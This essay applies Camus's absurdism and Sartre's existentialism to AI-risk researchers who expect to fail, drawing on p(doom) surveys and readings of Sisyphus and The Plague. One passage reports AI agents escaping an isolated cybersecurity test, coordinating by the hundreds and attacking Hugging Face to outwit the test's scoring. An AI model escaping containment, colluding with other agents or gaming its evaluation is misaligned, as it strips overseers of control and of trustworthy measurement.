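# Camus, Sartre and working against a catastrophe that will probably happen

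## What problem are these ideas meant to solve?

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most lists of such risks include nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and many now put advanced artificial intelligence (AI) near the top. A small profession works to reduce these risks. It includes researchers who try to make AI systems controllable, people who draft laws and treaties, and campaigners who want AI development to stop. Some of them carry on even though they believe they will probably fail. A few have looked for help in Albert Camus and Jean-Paul Sartre, two French writers of the 1940s who asked how a person should act when nothing guarantees the result.

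People who work on AI risk often state their expectations as a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number is less exact than it looks, because two people with the same p(doom) may be afraid of different things. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

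### How likely people in the field think failure is

The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the median was 10%. This definition differs from doom because it would include a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity even if the species recovered, but not a permanent loss of control that killed no one.

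AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks more directly how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In its latest round the median answer was 10% and the average about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. A year earlier the median had been 5%. Just over half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Only about one in ten of the researchers it invited replied.

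A median also doesn't show how far apart the individual answers are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examines the 1,321 replies that researchers gave to the same question in 2023, and the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also found a wide spread when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and according to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, some said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

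Well-known individuals disagree at least as much. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, gave 10 to 20% on CNN in August 2026, though Scribner also quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In September Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. The research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for over two decades, puts the probability of extinction much higher, at "upward of 90%", in MIRI's *The Problem*.

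That last figure assumes that governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also make a conditional claim, that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. So even the most pessimistic people in the field describe a task that could succeed, because governments could act and companies could stop, though they think this unlikely.

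Many of their colleagues do not expect to lose. A researcher at the survey median of 10% thinks humanity will probably survive, and works on AI risk because a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is intolerable. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report by SMARTmania on interviews with twelve current and former employees of the large AI companies, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and considers even that absurdly high. In the same interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Camus and Sartre might matter most to people who put the odds as high as Irving does, or higher, and the surveys suggest that these people are a minority.

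In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. Nobody died, and an attack on one company is a long way from extinction. But it gave the pessimists an example of something the field had worried about for years, many AI systems acting together outside the limits that people had set.

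Then in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). It is hard to say how many others changed their minds as he did, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had finished answering a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

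### From 80% to 79.9%

Suppose that a researcher puts the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people at 80%. She and her colleagues spend some years on a project, and it lowers the probability to 79.9%. The reduction is a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.001, and

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

The project saves 8 million lives in expectation, meaning on average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In this example either everybody dies or nobody does, so there is no particular group of 8 million people whom the project rescues.

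Suppose that, out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 800 end in catastrophe without a researcher's project and 799 with it. Humanity survives in 200 futures whether or not anyone does the work, and in one because of the work. The researcher will therefore probably see the catastrophe anyway. If she doesn't, she can't tell which of the 201 surviving futures she is in, and the chance that her project prevented the catastrophe is 1 in 201, or about half of one percent. Even if she could name a flaw she found in a system the week before its release, she would have to know that nobody else would have caught it and that it would have led to disaster before she could conclude that her work prevented one.

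The calculation is enough to show that there is reason to do the project, unless the same people could do more good elsewhere. The 80% does not affect this conclusion. A project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% also saves 8 million lives in expectation, so an optimist and a pessimist who agree that a project lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point will agree about its value.

They may well disagree about the tenth of a point. Nobody can measure it, and researchers' estimates of the whole risk run from 0% to 70%, so a claim to have moved it by 0.1 points is a guess based on another guess. Safety work could even increase the risk, if it helps a company build dangerous systems sooner. Nanda told interviewers that he would leave DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, left because he thought AI development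 needed real government oversight. Some philosophers also doubt that a small probability of an enormous benefit should govern what people do, although 1 in 1,000 is not very small, and drivers wear seat belts against much longer odds. These are all disputes about whether and where to act, and better evidence or better decision theory would help settle them.

Neither would help much with the separate question of how the researcher can live with the work, where the 80% matters a great deal. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, she could go to work expecting things to turn out well, but at 80% she expects that she, her colleagues and everyone they are trying to protect will die of the thing they are working on. She may wonder whether to have children, or whether to spend her remaining years on something else.

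Expected value is little comfort to the researcher because she gets only one try. A surgeon whose operation saves one patient in five loses most of them, but she operates hundreds of times and meets the people who lived, so she sees the average in her own career. The researcher's figure of 8 million lives correctly describes the choice she faced, but she will never meet anyone she knows is alive because of her.

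One easy way out is to persuade herself that the odds are better than she really thinks. That makes her days easier, but it also harms her judgement about what to do, since someone who believes the danger is nearly over will choose different projects from someone who believes it is close. The other easy way out is to give up, but then the 8 million expected lives are lost. She needs a way to keep the 80% in mind and still work. Yudkowsky proposed one in 2022 under the name "death with dignity". Camus had published his own eighty years earlier, though he wasn't writing about computers.

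### Camus, Sartre and two labels

Albert Camus (1913–1960) grew up poor in Algiers, under French rule. His father died in the First World War before Camus was a year old, and at seventeen Camus fell ill with tuberculosis, which returned throughout his life. During the German occupation of France he edited *Combat*, a Resistance newspaper. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1957. In the essay *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942) he described the absurd, the conflict between people's demand for meaning and a world in which they can find none. He responded with revolt, which meant living and acting in full awareness of that conflict, without resignation or false hope. The novel *The Plague* (1947) follows a doctor, Bernard Rieux, through an epidemic he cannot cure. In the play *The Just Assassins* (1949) and the long essay *The Rebel* (1951), Camus extended revolt to refusing injustice on behalf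 of others, and asked what it permits a rebel to do. Two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, he wrote in *Combat* that people would have to choose, before long, between collective suicide and an intelligent use of science.

Jean-Paul Sartre (1905–1980) was a Parisian philosopher, novelist and playwright, and for a time Camus's friend. His treatise *Being and Nothingness* (1943) is about human freedom and the ways in which people hide it from themselves. He called such self-deception bad faith, whether it concerns one's own freedom or the facts of one's situation. In October 1945 he defended his philosophy in a Paris lecture, which he published the next year as *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. In it he tells his listeners to act in "despair", by which he means relying only on what depends on one's own will and on the probabilities that make action possible. He and Camus fell out publicly in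 1952, after Sartre's journal printed a hostile review of Camus's *The Rebel*. Their quarrel was mostly about communism and political violence.

Popular accounts often call both Camus and Sartre existentialists. Sartre accepted the label. He held that "existence precedes essence", meaning that people are born with no fixed nature or purpose, make themselves into something through their choices, and are responsible for the result. Camus rejected the label, telling an interviewer in November 1945, less than three weeks after Sartre's lecture on existentialism, "No, I am not an existentialist." He said he had written *The Myth of Sisyphus* against the philosophers called existentialists. Commentators usually call his own position absurdism.

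Camus and Sartre both start from a world without a purpose laid down in advance, but they disagree about what a person can do about it. Sartre thought this leaves people free to create values by choosing, with no excuse if they choose badly. Camus did not think that choosing removed the absurd. He wanted to keep both the demand for meaning and the recognition that the world does not supply it, and to live well with that tension. By the time of *The Rebel*, he had also come to suspect that there is a human nature, something in people worth defending, which Sartre denied.

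For the researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80%, Sartre's philosophy is mainly relevant to what she is responsible for, and Camus's to how she can go on without a promise that the work will succeed. Neither philosophy began from a forecast, and the absurd as Camus described it would be just as real if everyone's p(doom) were zero.

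## What does Camus argue in The Myth of Sisyphus, and does it fit a task that might succeed?

Camus wrote *The Myth of Sisyphus* in 1940, the year France fell to Germany, and a Paris publisher released it in October 1942, during the occupation. In *The Myth Of Sisyphus And Other Essays*, Camus (1955) told American readers that he had moved beyond several of the positions he took in 1940, but he stood by the main conclusion that suicide is not legitimate even for someone who does not believe in God. The argument is about whether to go on living, so anyone applying it to whether to go on working has to check which steps still hold.

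### The absurd

Camus opens by calling suicide the only truly serious problem in philosophy. He ranks questions by what people do about the answers. Galileo took back a scientific truth as soon as it endangered his life, and Camus thinks that in a sense he was right, because whether the earth goes round the sun wasn't worth dying for. But people do kill themselves because they judge that life is not worth living. Camus suspects that people often confuse this judgement with a different one, that life has no meaning. He assumes that life has no meaning and asks whether it follows that life isn't worth living.

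Camus first describes moments when habit fails. A man gets up, takes the tram, works four hours, eats, works four more and sleeps, Monday to Saturday, until one day he asks why. Another man notices that he is thirty, and that he has spent his life longing for tomorrow although each day brings him closer to death. Someone watches a stranger talking on the telephone behind a glass partition, can't hear a word, and wonders why the stranger is alive. In a footnote, Camus says that these feelings may involve the absurd, but that listing them does not define it.

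Camus starts to define the absurd by looking at how people ordinarily use the word. If a man armed only with a sword attacks a group of machine guns, we call it absurd, though there is nothing absurd about a sword or a machine gun. The absurdity lies in the mismatch between what the man is trying to do and what he is up against, and the greater the mismatch, the greater the absurdity. Camus thinks human life as a whole contains a similar mismatch, between people's demand for meaning and "the unreasonable silence of the world". The absurd is the relation between the two, so it would disappear if nobody demanded meaning or if the world provided it. Camus says he doesn't know whether the world has a meaning beyond itself, and that for now he can't find out.

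### Suicide and the leap

Camus takes a rule from this definition, and much of the essay depends on it. The rule is that a solution to the absurd must not get rid of either side of the relation. Suicide breaks it by removing the person who asks. Camus thinks suicide is the opposite of revolt, an extreme form of acceptance in which a person sees the future he dreads and rushes towards it. He contrasts this person with a man condemned to death, who knows what is coming and refuses it to the last.

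A person can also break the rule by deciding that the world has a meaning after all. Camus calls this "philosophical suicide", or the leap, and he finds it in thinkers who described the absurd well and then escaped from it. Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish Christian philosopher, felt strongly that reason cannot make sense of existence. But he then treated this paradox as a mark of religious truth, so what had made him despair of life's meaning now gave life its meaning, and he accepted that this required him to sacrifice his intellect. Camus says that Kierkegaard wanted to be cured, and prefers the advice of the Abbé Galiani, an eighteenth-century Italian economist, that the important thing is to live with one's ailments. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, leapt toward reason. He began by describing experience without explaining it, and ended by asserting laws of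 thought that would hold even if there were no minds.

Camus objects that Kierkegaard, unable to bear the alternative, concludes more than he has grounds for. Kierkegaard asked what life would be but despair if there were only a bottomless void under everything, and Camus answers that "seeking what is true is not seeking what is desirable." He doesn't try to refute Kierkegaard's God. He even says that the leap is a legitimate attitude, and that the name "philosophical suicide" implies no judgement.

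That answer applies to the researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80%. She leaps if she tells herself that someone cleverer must have the problem under control, or that things have always worked out before. She also leaps if she rounds the 80% up to 100%. Certain doom would be a relief of sorts, because she could stop choosing between projects and wondering whether she had done enough.

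Camus's rule that he must preserve whatever he judges to be true is weaker than he makes it look. It is reasonable if it means that people shouldn't stop believing something because it hurts. But Camus also wants to preserve the painful relation itself, and that doesn't follow from its being real. A surgeon who finds a tumour must not deny that it is there, but she has good reason to cut it out. Camus could reply that nobody can cut out the absurd and that every apparent cure is a pretence, but then the rule requires only honesty. The researcher faces a kind of danger that people can sometimes remove. She should believe the 80% figure for as long as it is accurate, while working to lower it.

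The case against suicide has the same problem, because suicide ends a person's relation to the world without requiring them to lie about it. Camus makes a better argument near the start of the essay, where he points out that a life without meaning may still be worth living. If so, the lack of meaning is no reason to end it.

### Revolt, freedom and passion

After rejecting both suicide and the leap of faith, Camus draws three consequences from the absurd: revolt, freedom and passion. He describes revolt as "the certainty of a crushing fate, without the resignation that ought to accompany it". In this essay revolt is almost entirely a matter of awareness, so it doesn't require anyone to overthrow anything, and a junior post office clerk can manage it as well as a conqueror.

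Camus uses "freedom" to mean release from the future, and says the question of free will doesn't interest him. Most people live for aims. They weigh their chances, count on their retirement or their sons' work, and behave as the father or engineer they are preparing to be. Death makes these plans meaningless, and Camus concludes that "there is no future". A person who accepts this no longer has to live up to a role. Camus compares him to a prisoner on the morning of his execution, who has stopped caring about anything except life itself.

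Passion is the wish to use up everything that life offers. Camus argues that if nothing ranks one experience above another, then what counts is "not the best living but the most living". Two people who live the same number of years receive the same amount from the world, so living more means noticing more of it, rather than rushing about collecting experiences. An early death is the only loss that nobody can make up for, because forty conscious years do not equal sixty, however deeply someone has lived them.

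Camus says at this point that he has given up value judgements and is only drawing conclusions from facts. Yet he says that revolt gives life its value, and he plainly thinks a conscious life is better than a sleepy one. These may be good values, but he has not derived them from the silence of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Camus*, he "asserted rather than argued many of his main ideas", and there is "a certain sleight of hand" in his move from scepticism to recommending a way of life. He presents the absurd life vividly and relies on the reader to find it attractive.

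Freedom is the hardest of the three for the researcher to use. Camus says that life after the discovery of the absurd means "indifference to the future", but her job is to weigh her chances, and nobody can work to prevent a catastrophe without caring about the future. She may still feel some of that freedom, since a person who expects to have ten years left may worry less about job titles and what her old classmates think, but she still needs a pension if she has a 20% chance of growing old.

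Passion fits her better, and it gives her a reason for her work that Camus does not mention. If nothing can replace years of conscious life, then human extinction would be an enormous loss by his measure. In this essay, though, he applies that measure only to a person's own life.

### Why Camus distrusts hope

Early in the essay Camus calls hope "the fatal evasion". By hope he means both the hope of another life and the "trickery" of people who live for some great idea that is supposed to give life a meaning but ends up betraying it. He had already expressed this distrust in *Nuptials* (1938), his essays about the Algerian coast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his distrust of hope to Friedrich Nietzsche's reading of the Pandora myth, in which Zeus let out all the other evils and left hope in the box, where people treasure it as their greatest good. Nietzsche thought hope was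 the worst of the evils because people who expect a reward will let themselves be tormented for longer. Camus's objection is that hope distracts people from the only life they have.

Camus also insists that a total absence of hope "has nothing to do with despair". A person can stop expecting rescue and still enjoy swimming in the sea. In *Nuptials* he goes further and suggests that people experience the present fully only when they no longer count on anything after it.

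The researcher can believe in a 20% chance of survival without the kind of hope that Camus attacks as an evasion, as long as she doesn't treat it as a promise. Camus rarely separates believing that something is possible from relying on it for comfort. The distinction hardly matters for heaven, since nobody can estimate its probability or increase it by working, but it matters a great deal for a task that might succeed. Camus himself quotes the Russian philosopher Lev Shestov, another of the thinkers he accuses of making the leap, as saying that people turn to God only to obtain the impossible: "As for the possible, men suffice." Preventing a catastrophe made by human beings belongs with the possible.

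Some of Camus's remarks do condemn ordinary hope as well, including those about people who weigh their chances. If the researcher followed these remarks literally, she would have to treat 20% as zero, which would make her less lucid. Camus is more careful in his fiction. Meursault, the condemned murderer in *The Stranger* (1942), decides in his cell that the trouble with the guillotine is that it leaves no chance, and that even one chance in a thousand would make a great difference to him.

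### Sisyphus on the way down

The essay ends with the Greek myth. The gods have condemned Sisyphus to roll a rock up a mountain for ever, and each time it falls back down. In the versions Camus retells, Sisyphus earned this punishment by being too fond of life. He told a father which god had carried off his daughter, in exchange for water for the citadel of Corinth. He also put Death in chains. And when Pluto let him out of the underworld on an errand, he saw the sun and the sea again and stayed for years, until Mercury came to drag him back.

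Camus is most interested in Sisyphus's walk back down, when he has nothing to push and can think. Sisyphus knows exactly what is waiting for him at the bottom. Camus says that this knowledge makes the myth tragic, because there would be no torture if the hope of succeeding kept Sisyphus going at every step. But it also puts him above his punishment. The gods meant to crush him with futile labour, and he sees that it is futile, scorns it and goes back to the rock. Camus goes further and says that the walk can also be joyful. He writes that Sisyphus's fate belongs to him, that "The struggle itself toward the heights is enough to fill a man's heart", and that "One must imagine Sisyphus happy."

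Camus never shows that Sisyphus is happy. Clear knowledge plausibly protects Sisyphus from disappointment, since he expects the rock to fall, but a person can be free of disappointment and still be miserable. Camus admits that Sisyphus sometimes walks down in sorrow, when he remembers the earth too well, and calls this "the rock's victory". The "must" in the last line seems to express what Camus needs to be true, because if Sisyphus is wretched for ever, the gods were right about their punishment.

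### Taylor's two changes to the story

In the last chapter of *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor tested the myth by altering it in two ways. In the first version, the gods take a perverse kind of pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. The stones still fall back and he still achieves nothing, but he spends eternity doing the one thing he wants to do. In the second, his desires are unchanged, but the stones stay at the top and he builds a beautiful, lasting temple from them.

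Taylor doubted that building the temple would be a better fate for Sisyphus, even though his labour would finally have a point. Once Sisyphus finished, he would have an eternity to look at his temple, and he would be bored. Taylor concluded that the meaning of a life comes from a person's own will to do what he is doing, and that no lasting product can replace it. The philosopher Raymond Martin, quoted by Seryndelle on a personal website, dismissed as "hopelessly romantic" Taylor's idea that people have meaningful lives if they do what they love.

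Camus would presumably refuse the injection, because it cures Sisyphus by changing what he wants, which by Camus's rule is another leap. Camus's Sisyphus doesn't love rolling stones for its own sake. He knows the work is futile, and any joy he has must survive that knowledge.

The risk worker resembles the temple builder more than the other two, except that other people will live with the results of her work. If her project prevents a catastrophe, 8 billion people benefit even if she hated every day of it, whereas if she loves the project and it does nothing, only she benefits. She may be able to use Taylor's conclusion to judge whether her own life has meaning, but not whether the project is worth doing.

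His injection also resembles something that can go wrong in her profession. People come to enjoy the conferences, the forecasting and the company of clever colleagues, and after a few years they may want to keep working whether or not they are making progress. Camus's line about the struggle being enough would be dangerous for them to live by.

### Is defiance self-pitying?

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, thought that Camus had misunderstood where absurdity comes from. In "The Absurd" (1971) he began, as Camus had, with everyday cases, such as a man who declares his love over the telephone to a recorded announcement. Nagel argued that life as a whole is absurd because people can't help taking their lives seriously, yet can always step back and see that everything they take seriously is open to doubt. The clash is between two points of view held by the same person, "a collision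 within ourselves" (quoted in Modern Psychologist's *Nagel and Camus on the Absurd*). Even if a god announced the purpose of human life, people could step back from that too and ask why it mattered.

Nagel therefore saw no need for defiance, and called Camus's "romantic and slightly self-pitying". He thought the ability to step back is one of the most advanced and interesting things about human beings, and that a mouse escapes absurdity only because it lacks that ability. He also argued that if nothing matters from the outside point of view, then that doesn't matter either, so people can live with "irony instead of heroism or despair". *Absurdity, Incongruity and Laughter* (Plant, 2009) develops this criticism of Camus and argues that humour is an appropriate response to absurdity.

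Part of Nagel's objection doesn't apply to Camus because, as Modern Psychologist replies, Camus also thought that only self-aware creatures face the absurd. Camus wrote that the absurd "depends as much on man as on the world", and that if he were a cat among animals the problem would not arise. But Nagel is right that an answer from the world would not have to end the questioning, though Camus seems to assume it would.

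The charge of self-pity is harder to answer. Sisyphus can scorn the gods who condemned him, but nobody condemned Camus's readers, and it is hard to make sense of scorn for the universe. The conqueror, one of the characters Camus invents to illustrate the absurd life, even admits that he and his kind sometimes "feel pity" for themselves.

The best reply is that revolt can do without the scorn. Camus mostly asks for attention and a refusal of false comfort, and neither requires heroics. Irony can also become an escape, if someone steps back from every painful fact until none of them hurts. Irony may also be harder to achieve than Nagel supposed. The lecturer in Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) doubts that we can really imagine the outside perspective on our values.

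Nagel was not writing about disasters that people could prevent. From the ordinary point of view, which nobody can give up for long, the deaths of 8 billion people would matter as much as anything could. The researcher also has somebody to defy, since companies and governments make the decisions that create the danger. But she could still use some irony about herself. If she thinks of herself as Sisyphus, she is casting herself as the hero of a myth, though her project may reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

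### How far the researcher resembles Sisyphus

Sisyphus is certain to fail, whatever he does with the rock. He can change only his attitude, so a philosophy of attitude covers his whole situation. It covers just part of the researcher's, because her failure is probable rather than certain and what she does slightly affects the odds. She also has to keep asking whether she is working on the right problem.

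Camus comes nearest to the researcher's situation with the conqueror, who has joined the struggles of his time although he thinks he will never remake humanity. "Victory would be desirable", the conqueror says, but the only victory he recognises is an eternal one, which he can't have. The researcher's victory would keep people alive, but it would not be eternal. Humanity would still be mortal, and people would still ask what it was all for. The conqueror also confesses to "a liking for lost causes", which would be a serious fault in the researcher because it could lead her to choose the noblest project over the one most likely to work. Camus says he is not offering these characters as models.

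Sisyphus's punishment never ends, so he always gets another walk down the mountain. After an extinction, nobody would be left to take that walk, so any clarity the researcher reaches has to come before it. Her smaller failures are more like his. When a government drops a bill she helped draft, or a safety method that worked on small models fails on a large one, she has to start again the next morning. The essay fits these failures well, though unlike Sisyphus, she can learn from the last attempt.

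The gods forced Sisyphus to push his rock, but the researcher chose her work and can stop. She didn't choose the danger, which threatens her whether she works on it or not, but she did choose to risk failing to prevent it. When Camus says that the rock belongs to Sisyphus, he is asking him to adopt something that others imposed. The researcher's work belongs to her simply because she chose it, so she can't settle whether to continue by calling it her fate.

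The most important difference between Sisyphus's task and the researcher's is what success would be worth. If the rock stayed at the top of the mountain, nobody would be better off. Camus needs a worthless task because he wants a case in which nothing outside the struggle could justify it. He praises people who create "for nothing", knowing that it makes no fundamental difference whether their work lasts a day or for centuries. The researcher works because it matters how long humanity lasts. Her reason for working has to come from the people she might save, because if the struggle were enough, she would have no reason to prefer a project that lowers the risk to one that doesn't.

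The researcher may still find the struggle satisfying from day to day. Only her reason for doing the work has to depend on the result, so she can enjoy solving a problem, or the company of the people she solves it with, without first finding out whether humanity will survive. Camus's lucidity still applies, since it never depended on the odds. It rules out pretending that the danger is smaller than the evidence suggests or that the outcome is settled. His refusal of resignation also applies, with a better justification than he gave it, because resignation would make her failure more likely. She has to give up his indifference to the future, his claim that it makes no difference how long the work lasts, and his ban on hope where it would forbid honest estimates of the chance of success.

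Near the end of the essay, Camus advises creators and conquerors to try to free themselves even from their own undertakings by granting that the work "may well not be". He thinks this will let them work more freely. This is good advice for someone who expects to lose, provided she also keeps looking for ways to win, which Sisyphus never has to do. Dr. Rieux, the hero of Camus's next novel, *The Plague*, is more like her than Sisyphus is, because some of his patients recover.

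## Why does Dr. Rieux keep working in The Plague?

*The Plague* takes place in Oran, a port of 200,000 people on the Algerian coast, in an unspecified year of the 1940s. One April morning Dr. Bernard Rieux steps on a dead rat outside his surgery. Soon thousands of rats come up from the cellars to die in the streets, and then the caretaker of Rieux's building dies of a fever with swollen glands. Castel, an older doctor who once worked in China, recognises bubonic plague. Rieux remembers reading that plague killed 10,000 people in one day in Constantinople, but the figure means nothing to him until he pictures the audiences of five large cinemas dying in a heap in a town square.

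In *La Peste* (Camus, 1947), the prefect, who runs the local administration, calls the doctors together. Richard, a leading doctor in the town, says the matter needs thought because the legal measures are severe, using them would mean officially admitting to plague, and nobody is absolutely certain. Rieux answers that the question is whether the town needs the measures to stop the disease from killing half its people, not how severe they are. He doesn't claim to be certain, but he thinks waiting for certainty would do too much harm if the fear turned out to be right. This is also the usual argument for acting early on an existential risk. The doctors agree to proceed as if it were plague, but officials put up a few small posters where hardly anyone will see them and close the town only when about thirty people a day are dying.

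During the summer the hospitals fill up. Jean Tarrou, a visitor who keeps a notebook about the town, organises squads of volunteers to disinfect houses, move the sick and keep records. The serum from Paris becomes less effective, so Castel makes a new one from the local strain. In late October Rieux tries it on the magistrate Othon's young son, because the boy has no other chance. The boy holds out longer than the doctors expect, which prolongs his suffering, and Rieux and his friends watch him die.

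In January the plague retreats. Treatments that had failed for months, including Castel's serum, begin to work, although the doctors have changed nothing. The narrator, who turns out to be Rieux, finds it hard to call this a victory and thinks the disease may have worn itself out. Tarrou dies of plague shortly before the town's gates open. The next morning Rieux learns that his wife has also died, in the sanatorium where she went for treatment before the town closed.

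At the end of the novel, Rieux is in much the same position as a researcher working to prevent a catastrophe would be if humanity survived. He is alive, the danger has passed for now, and he can't tell whether his work made the difference. Much earlier in the novel, he explained why he was doing it.

### "An endless defeat"

Tarrou proposes the squads one evening at Rieux's flat and asks why Rieux is so devoted to his patients when he doesn't believe in God. Rieux says that if he believed in an all-powerful God, he would stop treating people and leave them to God. But he thinks nobody really believes in such a God, because nobody hands himself over completely. Rieux believes he is on the right road in fighting against creation as he found it.

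Rieux tells Tarrou that he entered medicine without thinking about it much, partly because it was a hard profession for a workman's son to enter. Later he heard a woman scream "Never!" as she died, and he found that he couldn't get used to watching people die.

Tarrou tells Rieux that his victories will only ever be temporary. Rieux says he knows, and that it is no reason to give up the fight. Tarrou agrees, but says he can now imagine what this plague must be for Rieux. "Yes," says Rieux. "An endless defeat." When Tarrou asks who taught him all this, Rieux answers "la misère", which is French for both poverty and suffering.

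Rieux calls his work a defeat because he is thinking about death in general, which no doctor will ever abolish. He keeps working because of his patients, and he sometimes saves one. A woman who recovers and lives for another thirty years has had those years, even though she eventually dies, so Rieux is right that a temporary success is still a success. This doesn't show that he should carry on if he never succeeds, and for much of the epidemic he almost never does. He can do little except diagnose the disease and have the patient taken away while the family begs him for pity. Even then, isolating one patient may save the neighbours.

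In the same conversation, Rieux tells Tarrou that he has a one in three chance of surviving. Tarrou says that such estimates are meaningless, and that plague once killed everyone in a Persian town except the man who washed the corpses. Rieux answers that the man only got his one chance in three, and Tarrou still volunteers. Rieux applies Camus's idea of lucidity to a practical decision. He gives the figure so that Tarrou knows what he is agreeing to, and one man's survival doesn't persuade him to raise it.

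### Rambert and the meaning of decency

Raymond Rambert, a journalist from Paris, is visiting Oran when the gates close, and the woman he loves is in France. He asks Rieux for a certificate saying that he doesn't have the plague. Rieux refuses because he can't know that this is true, and because Rambert could catch the disease on the way from the surgery to the prefecture. Rambert accuses him of living in abstractions, and Rieux wonders afterwards whether Rambert has a point. Rambert then turns to smugglers who might get him past the guards.

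While Rambert is waiting to leave the city, he has a long talk with Rieux and Tarrou. He fought on the losing side in the Spanish Civil War, and he has had enough of people who die for ideas. He no longer believes in heroism. He thinks it is easy, and he has learned that it is murderous. He wants to live and die for what he loves. Rieux tells him that he is absolutely right, and that he wouldn't talk him out of leaving for anything in the world. But Rieux also says that heroism has nothing to do with fighting the plague. Fighting it is a matter of "honnêteté", he says, though the idea may make people laugh. When Rambert asks what he means by it, Rieux says he doesn't know what it means in general, but in his own case it means doing his job.

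Rambert says angrily that he doesn't know what his own job is, and that perhaps he is wrong to choose love. Rieux says he isn't wrong. After Rieux leaves, Tarrou tells Rambert that Rieux's wife is in a sanatorium far from the town. Early the next morning Rambert telephones and offers to help until he can find a way out.

When Rambert gets the chance to leave Oran, he decides to stay, because he would be ashamed to be happy on his own. Rieux tells him there is no shame in preferring happiness, and that nothing in the world is worth turning away from what one loves, although he has done so himself without knowing why. He adds that people can't heal others and understand at the same time, so they had better get on with healing.

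Rieux doesn't treat decency as a duty he can impose on others. When he hears that the magistrate has been asking about Rambert's smugglers, he advises Rambert to hurry. A researcher who followed his example would keep working without despising a colleague who left to be with his children.

"Decency", the usual English translation of "honnêteté", loses part of its meaning. Stuart Gilbert's 1948 translation, the first in English, uses "common decency", which a student essay in Fresh Writing quotes. Robin Buss shortened it to "decency" in 2001. The French word ordinarily means honesty, and it can also mean integrity or fair dealing. An English reader may think of kindness and good manners, when Rieux is also talking about telling the truth. He calls the disease plague while officials are avoiding the word, and he won't sign a certificate he can't vouch for.

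Gilbert's translation also hides a link between Rieux and Tarrou. Daniel's *The Plague & The Plague* quotes Gilbert's version of a passage in which Tarrou describes "the good man" as someone who infects hardly anyone because his attention hardly ever lapses. Camus wrote "l'honnête homme", using the adjective form of Rieux's word. *More to Admire*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, complains that Gilbert "embroiders" Camus and prefers Laura Marris's more restrained translation. Twidle, in *We Are All in the Plague*, thinks that Buss also took fewer liberties than Gilbert.

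"Doing my job" isn't a sufficient definition of decency, because some jobs are harmful. A French policeman who rounded up Jews during the occupation could have said the same. Rieux's answer works because his job is to look after the sick and he is honest about whether he is succeeding.

### Two and two make four

After the squads have started work, the narrator says he doesn't want to make too much of them. He explains that exaggerating the importance of fine actions may pay "an indirect but powerful tribute to evil" (quoted in Hallam, *The Plague*, a 2020 student newspaper article). Praising a good action as extraordinary suggests that indifference is normal. The narrator thinks that people are more good than bad, that most of the evil in the world comes from ignorance, and that good intentions can do as much damage as malice when people don't understand what they are doing.

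The narrator then compares the volunteers with a schoolteacher. Nobody congratulates a teacher for teaching that two and two make four, though people may congratulate him on choosing a fine profession. At times in history, people have been killed for saying that two and two make four. Even then, the narrator says, what matters is whether two and two do make four, not the reward or punishment for saying so. In the same way, the volunteers had to decide whether there was plague in the town and whether they should fight it. There was, and fighting it was the only way to keep as many people as possible from dying, so the narrator considers their conclusion merely logical and sees nothing admirable in it.

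This is a good test for the researcher to apply to herself. Being remembered as a hero or a crank won't change whether AI is dangerous or whether her project makes it less so. If she needs to feel heroic, she may avoid dull work that would help more.
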